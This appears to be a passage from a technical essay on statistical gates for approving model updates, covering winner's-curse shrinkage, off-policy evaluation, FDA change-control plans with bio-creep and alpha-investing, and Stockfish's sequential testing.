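When a reader doubted that Lee and Shen's correction at Airbnb was very effective, Gelman recommended a multilevel model in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*. The model estimates how much true effects vary across experiments and pulls each measured effect towards the average. If true effects vary around zero with variance τ², the corrected estimate is the measured effect times τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the measured effect. Unlike Lee and Shen's correction, this gives a corrected estimate for each launch.

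Kessler applied the method to Amazon's experiments from 2023, assuming for simplicity that they all followed one launch rule. The corrected total was nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the measured gains. The correction also raised one product group's share of the total by around 40% and cut another's by about half. These figures depend on the assumed distribution of true effects. In Kessler's simulations, the method reduced the bias unless the company underestimated the standard deviation of the true effects by more than a factor of two.

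Repeating the measurement is a better check than a simulation. Deng and colleagues randomly split the users in each of 1,026 experiments into two halves. In 168 experiments, one half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1. The other half, which wasn't used for that selection, generally showed a smaller effect, and the gap was wider in experiments with fewer users. The largest effects hardly shrank. A correction that cuts every estimate by the same proportion therefore underestimates the effects of the best changes.

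*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that weakens as the measured effect grows. If τ and s are both 1, the simple method halves every estimate, so measured effects of 2 and 6 become 1.0 and 3.0. The new method gives 1.1 and 5.4. The researchers tested it on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated on new users. On average, the raw estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths, the simple correction by 1.121 and the new one by 1.012. The repeat results also contain noise that no correction can predict, so the improvement relative to the true effects is probably larger than these figures suggest.

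Mudd and colleagues point out that if a team tests the same change several times and keeps only the runs that pass, the estimate needs a further correction beyond shrinkage to account for that selection. The same problem arises when an update gate lets developers resubmit a rejected challenger.

A better estimate of the gain does not necessarily lead to a better choice of version. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners*, uncorrected averages worked best for picking the winner, but they worked best for estimating its value only when the versions differed greatly. When the versions were similar, the better estimates came from cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another. A gate can therefore rank challengers by their raw scores and report a corrected gain for the one it promotes.

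A launch rule can overfit if a company chooses it by checking which rule would have done best in past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this bias persists even with infinitely many experiments if each has a limited sample. Splitting the data within each experiment greatly reduces the bias.

### Logs shaped by the incumbent

Experiments take time and expose users to untested versions, so teams often judge challengers on historical logs instead. This is harmless for tasks such as reading scanned invoices, where the correct answer is the same whichever model is used. But a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a website learns whether a visitor clicks an item only if it shows the item. The log then contains outcomes only for the incumbent's choices, so teams have to extrapolate to judge a challenger that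 chooses differently.

The incumbent's log can lack any data on a new model's choices. Yelp's *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (2022) discusses choosing photos for advertisements, where an old rule and a new model typically pick different ones. In its example, the rule's top three photos and the model's top three do not overlap. If the site had shown only the rule's photos, its log would contain no clicks on any of the model's.

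How a team treats photos that visitors never saw determines which version benefits. Counting them all as not clicked favours the incumbent, because the challenger gets no credit for its new choices.

Scoring both versions only on the cases with known outcomes can favour the challenger. Suppose two models' credit scores each have a correlation of 0.5 with creditworthiness among all applicants, and their errors are independent. The lender approves the half of applicants whom the incumbent scores highest. If all these quantities are normally distributed, the incumbent's correlation among the borrowers is only 0.33, while the challenger's is 0.47. The models are equally good, but the borrowers all have high scores from the incumbent, so those scores vary less and are less useful for predicting who will repay.

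Using a model fitted to past borrowers to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid often favours a challenger that would lend more freely. If loan officers refused some applicants for reasons missing from the data, those applicants are worse risks than borrowers with the same recorded details, so the model underestimates their risk. This bias disappears if, among applicants with the same recorded details, the refusals were unrelated to risk. It also does not affect a challenger that is simply stricter than the incumbent, because the log already contains the outcome of every loan it would grant.

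A more reliable method needs some randomness in the incumbent's decisions. *Inverse probability weighting* uses only the logged cases in which the challenger would have made the same decision as the incumbent, and divides each outcome by the probability that the incumbent would make that decision. A case with a probability of one in ten therefore counts ten times. The average is unbiased if the team knows the probabilities and has not used the same cases to develop the challenger, and if the incumbent had some chance of making every decision the challenger would make. A lender that always refuses low-scoring applicants does not meet the last condition. It would have to lend to some of them at random, and accept the extra defaults, to get the data.

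### Policies judged by the model that chose them

Weighting becomes very noisy when there are many possible decisions, and analysts then often rely on predictions alone. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An analyst fits a model to past cases, uses it to predict the outcome of every possible decision in each new case, and chooses the decision with the highest prediction. The analyst then averages those highest predictions to estimate how well the new policy will do. Choosing the highest prediction favours decisions that the model overrates, and the same errors inflate the estimate.

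Analysts defend such estimates by saying that the model is accurate and well calibrated on held-out data, that past decisions were random, or that they evaluated the policy with a second model fitted to separate data. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all three claims are true and the policy still fails. A decision-maker sets a treatment level between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at, say, 0.99 and then drops to zero at 1. Past levels were uniformly random, and the analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data.

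The line fits well, with a root-mean-square error of about 6% of the maximum outcome, because it is badly wrong only at levels above 0.99. But the line keeps rising there, so the analyst chooses level 1 and expects 99.5% of the maximum outcome, when the actual outcome is zero. Fitting a second line to new data does not help because it would be the same line.

A more flexible model could learn the drop, but with limited data such models need *regularisation*, which shrinks estimates that the data only weakly support. Bastani and colleagues show that this can cause the same failure. Suppose refugees' job prospects depend on one personal trait and not on where they live, and nearly all past refugees went to town B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect equally between the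 two explanations. It still predicts well for B, but it wrongly predicts that people with low values of the trait would do better in town A.

If one standard deviation of the trait is worth b, the policy's estimated value is too high by about 0.2b on average. A second sample gives nearly the same error because the penalty splits the effect the same way, though more data would eventually remove the error. Separate samples can't remove the winner's curse here because the predictions are biased and the policy selects the cases where they are too high. They remove it when a company compares whole versions in an A/B test, because each version's average on new users is unbiased.

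To see how large the false gains can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States. They made employment depend on the person and on the location separately, so that matching particular people to particular locations had no benefit. Since every location had a fixed number of places, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to assign 1,000 more. With the prediction and evaluation method from an influential 2018 study, the estimated gain in employment was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates of the gain for real refugees range from 22% to 75%.

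Other models gave smaller false gains in this simulation, but their ranking changed under other settings. Refitting the models to resampled training data did not reliably remove the bias. Inverse probability weighting was right on average but too noisy to be useful. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 refugees would already be in the location the new policy assigned them. With a true employment rate of 34%, the weighted estimate would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

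The simulation shows that the evaluation method can report a large gain where none exists, but it does not show that the real assignments fail. Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism before publication with the 2018 study's authors, who have since produced estimates that do not rely on predicted outcomes, to provide stronger evidence for the gains.

Published studies often evaluate a decision policy with the same model that chose it. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* for papers that fitted a model to data, used it to optimise decisions and reported the improvement. Of the 55 papers, 53 relied on predicted outcomes, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the model that had chosen it. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy in support. Only nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, and none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.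 The search favoured papers that reported a gain in their abstracts, so these shares do not describe all research in the field. A flawed evaluation also does not prove that a particular gain was false.

An update gate has the same problem if the same predictive model is used both to design the challenger and to fill in the outcomes missing from the log. Bastani and colleagues suggest considering fewer policies, or choosing the policy with the best chance of a statistically significant gain under a valid evaluation. Other researchers keep the new policy close to the old one, where the log has more relevant cases. These approaches all give up some possible improvement for a more trustworthy estimate.

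### Deployments that change behaviour

Even an accurate evaluation can go out of date once a new model is in use, because people change their behavior in response to it. Some viewers avoid clicking on a video they would enjoy because they expect weeks of similar recommendations, according to a researcher interviewed by Columbia Business School. Their clicks then misrepresent their preferences. A short A/B test can miss responses that develop slowly. Good results from users before release do not guarantee success either. OpenAI had such results for a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

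*When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) uses the term *improvement fidelity* for the extent to which measured improvements remain improvements after deployment. The paper compares two measurements of the difference between challenger and incumbent. One comes from an evaluation that is easy to run, such as a backtest. The other comes from evaluating each version in the world that results from deploying it, including other agents' reactions. A *reversal* is an update that does better than the incumbent on the first measurement but worse on the second.

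They tested this in simulation on 90 decisions, with 30 each in Leduc poker and Kuhn poker, which are simplified poker games, and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. Each decision was a choice between candidate updates and keeping the incumbent. In 51 of the 90 decisions, none of the options that looked best in the evaluation before deployment was among the best after deployment. An option that falls short of the best can still beat the incumbent, so this does not mean that 51 updates did harm.

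A separate experiment in Leduc poker directly measured how often updates that had looked like improvements made things worse. The rate was 2.5% when opponents had one step to adapt to the new policy and 51.7% when they had eight. Poker opponents benefit from exploiting a change in play, so these rates don't show how often updates backfire where users are indifferent or cooperative. Financial markets are closer to poker, as the decline of published stock predictors suggests.

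An evaluation that is accurate for most models can still misjudge the updates that are proposed. Wang and colleagues prove this with a list of policies whose true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The evaluation scores every policy correctly except two neighbours, whose values it swaps. With 100 policies, its average error is only 0.0002. But if the system that proposes updates always suggests replacing the better of those two with the worse, every measured improvement is a loss. A team should therefore check its backtest on the kinds of updates that its developers or automated proposer produce.

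Testing every candidate in an environment that responds to its actions is often impractical. Wang and colleagues propose PIVOT-KG, a method that reserves these realistic tests for the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four realistic tests, the average shortfall from the best option was 0.0055 with PIVOT-KG, compared with 0.0435 when the candidates to test were picked at random. The method also helped clearly in Leduc poker, but the benefit was tiny in Kuhn poker and the main Melting Pot result was inconclusive. Two earlier driving experiments found no clear benefit with two tests for five candidates. Choosing the right candidates to test does not help if the results are too noisy to distinguish them.

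## Medical software updated under a fixed approval rule

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally required makers of diagnostic software to lock their algorithms before sale and to submit later updates for separate review. Locking stops a model from learning from cases collected after its release. In 2019 the agency proposed that a company could describe the changes it expected to make and how it would test them. If the FDA approved both, the company could deploy any update that passed the tests without further review. The approved procedure is an update gate, and a weak one could let a diagnostic model get worse over many updates before a regulator looked at it again.

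The proposal did not include a specific gate, so Feng, Emerson and Simon designed several and compared them in simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They assumed that a manufacturer might propose any change, including one that makes the software worse. Some harmful changes would be honest mistakes, such as a simpler model that turns out to be less accurate. Others could make the manufacturer money, because competitors struggle to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and customers may pay more for a version they believe is improved.

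### Non-inferiority tests and bio-creep

Diagnostic models are usually judged on at least two scores. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it clears. A good update may raise one and slightly lower the other, so requiring improvement on both would block many useful updates. Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it improves at least one score and lowers no score by more than a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*. Drug trials also use these margins because a new drug with fewer side effects can be worth having even if it works slightly less well.

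A non-inferiority test only has to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. In a simple test of accuracy alone, with a margin of 5 points and the 400 items from the earlier example, a challenger passes at the one-sided 5% level if it scores no more than 2.4 points below the incumbent. One that is truly 2 points worse passes about 60% of the time. With 6,400 items, the cut-off moves to 4.3 points below, and the same challenger passes almost every time. A larger test set therefore does not prevent this kind of false promotion, though it would if the gate required a gain.

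If the gate compares the next challenger with this weaker version, the tolerated losses add up. After k promotions, a score can be k margins below where it started. Ten promotions with a 5-point margin could lower the score by 50 points, even with no testing errors. Statisticians who study drug trials call this decline *bio-creep*, which can occur when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed.

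Requiring each update to improve one of the two scores halves the worst-case decline but does not prevent it. If updates alternate between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity by the full margin, while barely improving the other score, each score falls by about 25 points after ten promotions.

### Limiting errors with alpha-investing

Feng and colleagues compared gates with three kinds of reference: the latest approved model, the first model, and all earlier approved models. Gates that use only the latest or the first model test every challenger at the 5% level, with no limit on errors over a long series of updates. Gates that use all earlier models limit these errors through *alpha-investing*, which treats the significance level (alpha) as a budget to use across tests.

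The simpler of these gates limits the significance levels of its tests to a total of 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Testing four challengers at the 5% level reaches that limit, and each 0.05 becomes available again when its test drops out of the window. If a manufacturer proposes one model per step and the gate divides the total evenly, each test runs at a level slightly above 1%.

A *bad approval* means approving a model that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. The expected number of bad approvals in a window is at most the sum of the levels spent, so it cannot exceed 0.2, or about one bad approval every 75 steps. An endless window would give a lifetime guarantee, but the gate would never recover any of its budget and would eventually approve almost nothing.

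Comparing a challenger with many earlier models does not use more of the budget. The gate runs the comparisons in order, from the oldest model to the latest, each at the full significance level, and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad challenger only if the challenger passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the level of one test. The extra comparisons make approval harder for a good challenger, because it must pass them all.

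A challenger can wait several steps for approval while evidence accumulates, and the thresholds account for the repeated checks. The tests use only data collected after the manufacturer proposes the model, so its developers cannot have fitted it to that data.

Under the second gate with an error budget, an approved model becomes the new *benchmark* if it proves superior to the previous one, with no margin allowed. Each new benchmark adds 0.2 to the budget for that window, so two raise it from 0.2 to 0.6. Other approvals add nothing, because otherwise a manufacturer could increase the budget by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other.

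### Which reference worked best

Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to cause bio-creep. Each challenger was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated from one challenger to the next. Two such updates in a row lower both scores by a net 1.25 points. The margin was 5 points, and they ran the simulation 50 times for 200 steps each.

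About nine updates per run passed the gate that compared them with the latest model, and specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. Both gates with error budgets approved only about one update and kept the scores near 0.78. The gate that compared updates with the first model did equally well, so an error budget was not needed to prevent the decline.

The ranking changed in a second simulation, where challengers improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The gate that compared challengers with the latest model ended with the highest specificity, 0.801, though the gates with error budgets scored only 0.2 points lower. The gate that compared them with the first model approved about 42 updates and ended at 0.749. The first model's specificity was only 0.697, so a challenger could lose most of the improvement made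 since then and still pass.

The gate that compares challengers with the latest model probably avoided bio-creep here because both scores rose and fell together. A challenger that is worse on both scores cannot show the required improvement on one. In the first simulation, every challenger could show that improvement, so this gate is most vulnerable to updates that improve one score while worsening another.

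Two further simulations tested how much improvement is lost through caution when most updates are good. In one, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. In the other, each challenger was 4 points better than the latest approved model on both scores. The table gives specificity for all four simulations.

| Gate | Worsening challengers, end of run | Rising and falling challengers, end of run | Retraining on more data, average over run | Large improvements, average over run |
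|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Approve every update | no better than chance | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Test against the latest model | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Test against the first model | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| Test against all earlier models, fixed error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| Test against all earlier models, budget grows with benchmarks | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.757 |

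In the retraining simulation, the gates with error budgets averaged 7 points lower specificity and about 10 points lower sensitivity than approving every update. Most of this gap came from delayed approvals. All the gates that allowed updates ended within about half a point of each other on specificity, because a gate that misses several small improvements can still detect their combined effect later. But during a delay of months or years, patients are diagnosed using a worse model.

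The fixed budget may be stricter than it needs to be. In these four simulations, the gate averaged at most 0.02 bad approvals in any window, a tenth of what the budget allowed. Feng and colleagues suggest that better ways of allocating the budget could speed up good updates. They also conclude that no fully automatic gate can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. Human experts could instead review the software thoroughly every couple of years, they suggest, with an automatic gate handling updates in between.

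### When the patient population changes

These guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. Feng and colleagues tested this assumption by making the models' performance rise and fall in a regular cycle. Every challenger was worse on average than the approved model. When all the models' performance rose and fell together, the fixed-budget gate still rejected nearly all the bad challengers. When their cycles were half a period apart, a challenger could outperform the approved model for a while, and the gate approved some challengers on that evidence.

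In that case, the model updated under the gate ended with a specificity of 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the model that was never updated. These final figures exaggerate the harm because the runs happened to end at a good point in the original model's cycle. Averaged over the whole run, specificity was 0.687 with the gate and 0.711 without updates. Feng and colleagues recommend using the gate only after checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable.

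Leaving a model unchanged also carries risks when patients or medical practice change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a system that runs several approval strategies in parallel and learns how much weight to give each in its predictions. The strategies range from approving every update to never using any of the manufacturer's models. After each batch of new cases, the system multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where loss is the strategy's average error on that batch and λ sets the speed of learning, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. With λ at 1.6, the average value in Feng's simulations, a strategy whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's loses about 15% of its relative weight in one step and about 80% in ten.

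The system can also *abstain*, which in practice would mean referring the patient to a human expert or ordering more tests. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss. If every model starts performing badly, weight moves to the strategy that always abstains. Feng proved that the system's average loss over time can be kept below this fixed loss plus a margin. The proof requires a known limit on how far the population can shift between steps. The guarantee is fairly loose, since the margin in the simulations was 60% of the loss from abstaining.

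Feng simulated two changing and two stable populations, with 75 new cases at each of 50 steps. Repeated significance tests worked well in the stable populations but badly when the population shifted each time a model was approved. A strategy designed for hostile changes did well in that shifting population but badly in the stable ones. The learning system with twelve strategies matched or beat the best of the four standard fixed strategies in every simulation.

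The results were less dramatic on real hospital data. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records from Boston to predict deaths in hospital, and simulated a manufacturer that retrained its model every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while repeated tests and the learning system both had a loss of about 0.08. The dates in the records had been randomly shifted within a year to protect privacy, which probably hid some of the change over time.

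Feng also used Yelp reviews, which have exact dates, to predict star ratings from text. The average error of a model trained only on reviews from January 2008 grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over the decade. Repeated tests worked best, and the learning system did almost as well. Both experiments had accurate labels for every case and only one score to control, whereas a hospital would have to track several scores and might wait months for reliable diagnoses.

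### What the FDA asks of an update's comparison

The FDA calls such an approval rule a *predetermined change control plan*. According to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026), a 2022 law explicitly authorised the agency to accept these plans. The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected impact. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. A significant change outside the plan is likely to need a new submission.

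In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original device and the last modified version. Manufacturers should choose the acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance, and should not deploy a change that fails. They may repeat a failed test if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Without this condition, they could repeat the test until a bad update passed by luck. Manufacturers set the sample size and acceptance criteria themselves, and could use an error budget like the one Feng and colleagues designed.

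Comparing each update with the original device prevents unlimited bio-creep. If every version must stay within 5 points of the original, no series of updates can lower a score by more than that, apart from errors in testing. But this does not protect improvements made after release. Suppose sensitivity rises from 70% to 80%, and three further updates lower it to 76%, 72% and 68%. Each of the three is 4 points below the previous version and at most 2 points below the original, so all three could pass a non-inferiority test on sensitivity with a 5-point margin. A gate that also compared each update with every earlier version should reject the one at 72%, which is 8 points below the best.

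A separate rule covers devices that qualify for sale by showing *substantial equivalence* to an older device. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes made under the older device's plan. A modified version can serve as the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Small losses could still add up across several clearances, but the FDA would review each one.

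Apple's Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature 2.0 looks for signs of atrial fibrillation in Apple Watch data. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that Apple's plan for the feature includes tests to show that changed algorithms remain substantially equivalent to version 2.0. Because that reference is fixed, the tests prevent a gradual decline from version 2.0. If equivalence to version 2.0 were the only requirement, however, an update could lose any later gains and still pass.

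### Reusing medical test data

The gates that Feng and colleagues designed need new cases for every challenger, which can take a long time to collect. The company GRAIL, for example, was evaluating a blood test for cancer against diagnoses made within 30 months. A manufacturer that updated such a test every few months could not wait for complete results each time, so it might reuse stored cases.

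In its guidance, FDA recommends keeping test data away from the model's developers. It also asks manufacturers that plan to use the same test data several times how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data from the results. Adaptive reuse is possible even when the individual cases are hidden, because developers still learn from the scores.

Feng and colleagues mention methods from machine-learning competitions for ranking many successive entries on the same test data. These methods cannot evaluate an update that needs a measurement missing from the stored cases. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where adding an informative biomarker can improve a model much more than retraining it on the old measurements.

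Generative AI may make even the comparison with the previous version difficult. In August 2026, FDA (2026) requested public comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such devices may change when the underlying model changes. If another company supplies that model and withdraws the old version, the device maker can no longer run the incumbent on new cases and must rely on the incumbent's stored answers to old cases.

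## Game-playing programs that must beat their predecessor

Developers of Go and chess programs can have the two versions play new games for every comparison, so challengers cannot adapt to stored answers and the incumbent does not keep a lucky score from an earlier comparison. The rules of the game decide who won, so no grader can favour one version. But developers still select among many challengers, and a match measures strength against only one opponent.

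### AlphaGo Zero's evaluator

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go entirely from games against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search used the network to choose moves, and the resulting games became training data. According to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. To take over generating the training games, it had to win more than 55% of the match games, a margin meant to avoid "selecting on noise alone".

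These games had no draws, so a network as strong as the incumbent would win 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. It needed 221 wins to pass, and would reach that about 2% of the time if the games were independent. The three-day training run had 700,000 steps and therefore about 700 matches. If every new network had only equalled the incumbent, about 14 would have passed. The evaluator also rejected many real improvements, because a network that would win 52% of games in the long run passes only about one match in ten.

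Those rejections did little harm because training continued from the latest network whether or not it had passed, so small gains could build up until a later network cleared the margin. The matches also required relatively few games, about 280,000 compared with 4.9 million for self-play.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped the evaluator in AlphaZero, the program they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero keeps a single network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest version. It beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so strong play did not depend on the gate. The match is weak evidence on whether removing the gate helped, because AlphaZero also trained on batches twice as large and differed in other ways.

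A gate is less useful when most updates are improvements, as in Feng and colleagues' simulation of retraining on more data. A bad update also does less harm in AlphaZero, where it only produces some poor training games before the next update, than in a diagnostic model, where it can harm patients.

### Stockfish's sequential test

The chess engine Stockfish improves through much smaller steps. Programmers propose changes, called patches, and volunteers' computers play each patched version against the current one on a system called Fishtest. Most useful patches gain only an Elo point or two, while AlphaGo Zero's 55% margin corresponds to 35 Elo. *Elo* is a scale of playing strength on which a one-point lead between nearly equal players adds about 0.14 percentage points to the expected score, counting a draw as half a win.

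Measuring such small gains takes tens or hundreds of thousands of games, so Fishtest stops each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* describes the method, the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses. H0 is that the patch gains a small amount or nothing, and H1 is that it gains somewhat more. As games finish, Fishtest updates the *log-likelihood ratio* (LLR), the logarithm of how many times more probable the results are under H1 than under H0. The patch passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94.

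The bound of 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, so any sequence of results that ends at the upper bound is about 19 times as probable under H1 as under H0. If 95% of tests reach that bound when H1 is true, only 5% can reach it when H0 is true. This holds however often the program checks the score, so constant checking does not inflate the error rate as it would in an ordinary test. When tests for language-model agents are allowed to stop at any time, they rely on related reasoning.

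Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires a patch to pass two tests. The first uses a short time control of 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the second uses a long one of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A patch that passes both still needs human review.

The two hypotheses are stated in *normalised Elo*, which divides the average lead by the standard deviation of a game's result. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that this makes a test's expected length independent of the draw rate and the openings. In recent tests, one normalised point has equalled about half an ordinary Elo point. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as 0 and 2 normalised points at the short time control, and 0.5 and 2.5 at the long one. For *simplifications*, which remove code, they are −1.75 and 0.25 at both time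 controls.

With these values, testing an equally strong version takes about 160,000 short games on average. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would take about 330,000. The table gives the chance that a patch passes both stages, assuming its normalised gain is the same at both time controls.

| True gain, normalised Elo | Ordinary patch passes both tests | Simplification passes both tests |
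|---|---|---|
| −1 | almost never | 10% |
| 0 | 0.06% | 81% |
| 1 | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 77% | almost always |
| 3 | 99% | almost always |

### A network update from November 2025

Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network, which its developers also update through Fishtest. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251130-2058* (2025) records the results for one new network. At the short time control, the network won 34,028 games, lost 33,570 and drew 63,122. Its average score was 50.18%, a lead of about 1.2 Elo.

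Fishtest groups games into pairs. In each pair, the two versions play the same opening with colours switched, so an opening that favours White helps each of them once. In this test, scoring by pairs cut both the variance and the number of games needed almost in half. The resulting standard deviation per game was 0.258.

A short formula, similar to one in code by Dorus, in *Test overshoot*, approximates the LLR:

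LLR ≈ n·(t₁ − t₀)·(t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

Here n is the number of games, and t is the average score minus one half, divided by the standard deviation per game. The values t₀ and t₁ are the gains under H0 and H1 in normalised Elo, divided by 347 to put them on the same scale as t. For the new network, t is 0.00175/0.258 = 0.0068, t₀ is 0 and t₁ is 2/347 = 0.00576. The formula gives

130,720 × 0.00576 × (0.0068 − 0.00288) ≈ 2.95,

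which is just above the upper bound, so the network passed the first test.

Of 51,144 games at the long control, it won 13,140 and lost 12,794, a lead of about 2.35 Elo. The LLR again ended at 2.95, after fewer than half as many games as at the short control because the measured lead was larger. The two tests took almost 182,000 games. The standard error of the short-control score was 0.07 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in AlphaGo Zero's matches.

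### Gains that shrink when measured again

The gate is strict enough that, of 6,000 ordinary patches with no effect, only about four would pass both tests by luck on a single try. Programmers can submit variations of a failed idea, which makes a lucky pass more likely, and Stockfish generally limits them to four or five tries. Two small patches that failed narrowly may also be retested together.

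Patches that simplify the code can pass despite a small loss in strength, as medical updates can under a non-inferiority margin. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026) records one that passed after losing 135 more games than it won, out of 364,768, at the short time control, a measured loss of about 0.1 Elo. But each simplification is tested against the latest version, so small losses could accumulate (bio-creep) unless other patches make up for them.

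The winner's curse also affects the gains that Stockfish publishes. In the forum thread *Stockfish patches* (2019), Uri Blass added up the published long-time-control estimates for changes accepted in December 2018 and January 2019 and got about 42 Elo. In July 2019, after five more months of accepted changes, a direct match against Stockfish 10, released in November 2018, showed a gain of only 24 ± 2.4 Elo.

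Another participant, Michel, replied that Fishtest's estimates are unbiased (equally likely to be too high or too low) across all tested patches, but not across only those that pass. Michel had earlier estimated from about 6,000 patches that true gains follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1.0 Elo and a standard deviation of 1.1. By that estimate, about 18% of proposed patches make the engine stronger. If the November 2025 network had been a patch drawn from that distribution, its gain of 2.35 Elo at the long time control would shrink to about 1.3. New networks may well gain more than typical patches, so the real correction could be smaller.

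Blass wanted the project to play 40,000 extra games after each acceptance to get an unbiased estimate. Michel preferred to spend the computing time on testing more patches. The estimate would have had a margin of error of about 2 Elo, too wide to distinguish a typical accepted patch from a worthless one. The extra games would be more useful for measuring the combined gain of many patches. Stockfish's *regression tests* do this by playing the current version against an older release, which serves as a fixed reference model.

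Selection bias is probably not the only reason for the gap between 42 and 24 Elo. Blass pointed out that programmers may test two patches separately against the same incumbent and then add both without testing the combination. The patches' gains overlap if both fix the same weakness, and the patches can also interfere with each other.

Stockfish's developers removed five accepted patches in January 2020 after a regression test showed a loss (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848*, 2020). *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020) notes that developers had assumed for over a decade that the gains from small, independent changes generally add up. A negative result for the group does not show which patches were harmful, or whether they were harmful only in combination.

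Fishtest plays new games for each test but starts them from a reused collection of positions, called an opening book. Patches that suit those positions are more likely to pass, and the Stockfish project warns that the measured gains from such patches may shrink when a test uses a different book. The book therefore acts as a reused selection set, although it creates less bias than a list of questions with fixed answers. If developers choose a new book by comparing how clearly the current engine beats an older one with each book, the same bias favors the current book, because it helped select the engine's patches.

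### Strength against one opponent

A challenger can beat the incumbent by exploiting a weakness that other opponents do not have. Suppose it learns a trap that turns 5% of its games against the incumbent from draws into wins. Its score rises by 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 Elo, and it passes Fishtest's short test after only about 5,000 games. It is no stronger than before against engines that avoid the trap. A series of such victories could even form a cycle, with each version beating its predecessor and the first version beating the final one.

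Silver and colleagues tried to avoid a related problem in their AlphaGo Zero ratings. They included the earlier AlphaGo programs' matches against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation, because "self-play bias" would otherwise have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. But they saw no sign of training going in circles, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

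Independent rating lists offer a check on Stockfish's gains. The project measures each release against an older Stockfish and reports the largest gain. It reports up to 20 Elo for version 17.1 and up to 46 for version 18, both over version 17, which implies a gain of about 26 from 17.1 to 18. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a chess programmer using the name Rebel measured 28 Elo for that step, from games against nine other opponents.

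Other results are lower. A forum post in *Stockfish 17.1 is here + quick survey* quotes a list on which version 17.1 is rated 11 Elo above version 17, with a margin of error of 4 Elo on each rating. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates all three versions at short, long and very long time controls.

| Versions | Project's own tests | Individual outside results | Computer Chess Index, short / long / very long |
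|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 17.1 | up to 20 Elo | 11 Elo | 2 / 10 / 8 Elo |
| 17.1 to 18 | about 26 Elo, by subtraction | 28 Elo | 29 / 0 / 19 Elo |
| 17 to 18 | up to 46 Elo | — | 31 / 10 / 27 Elo |

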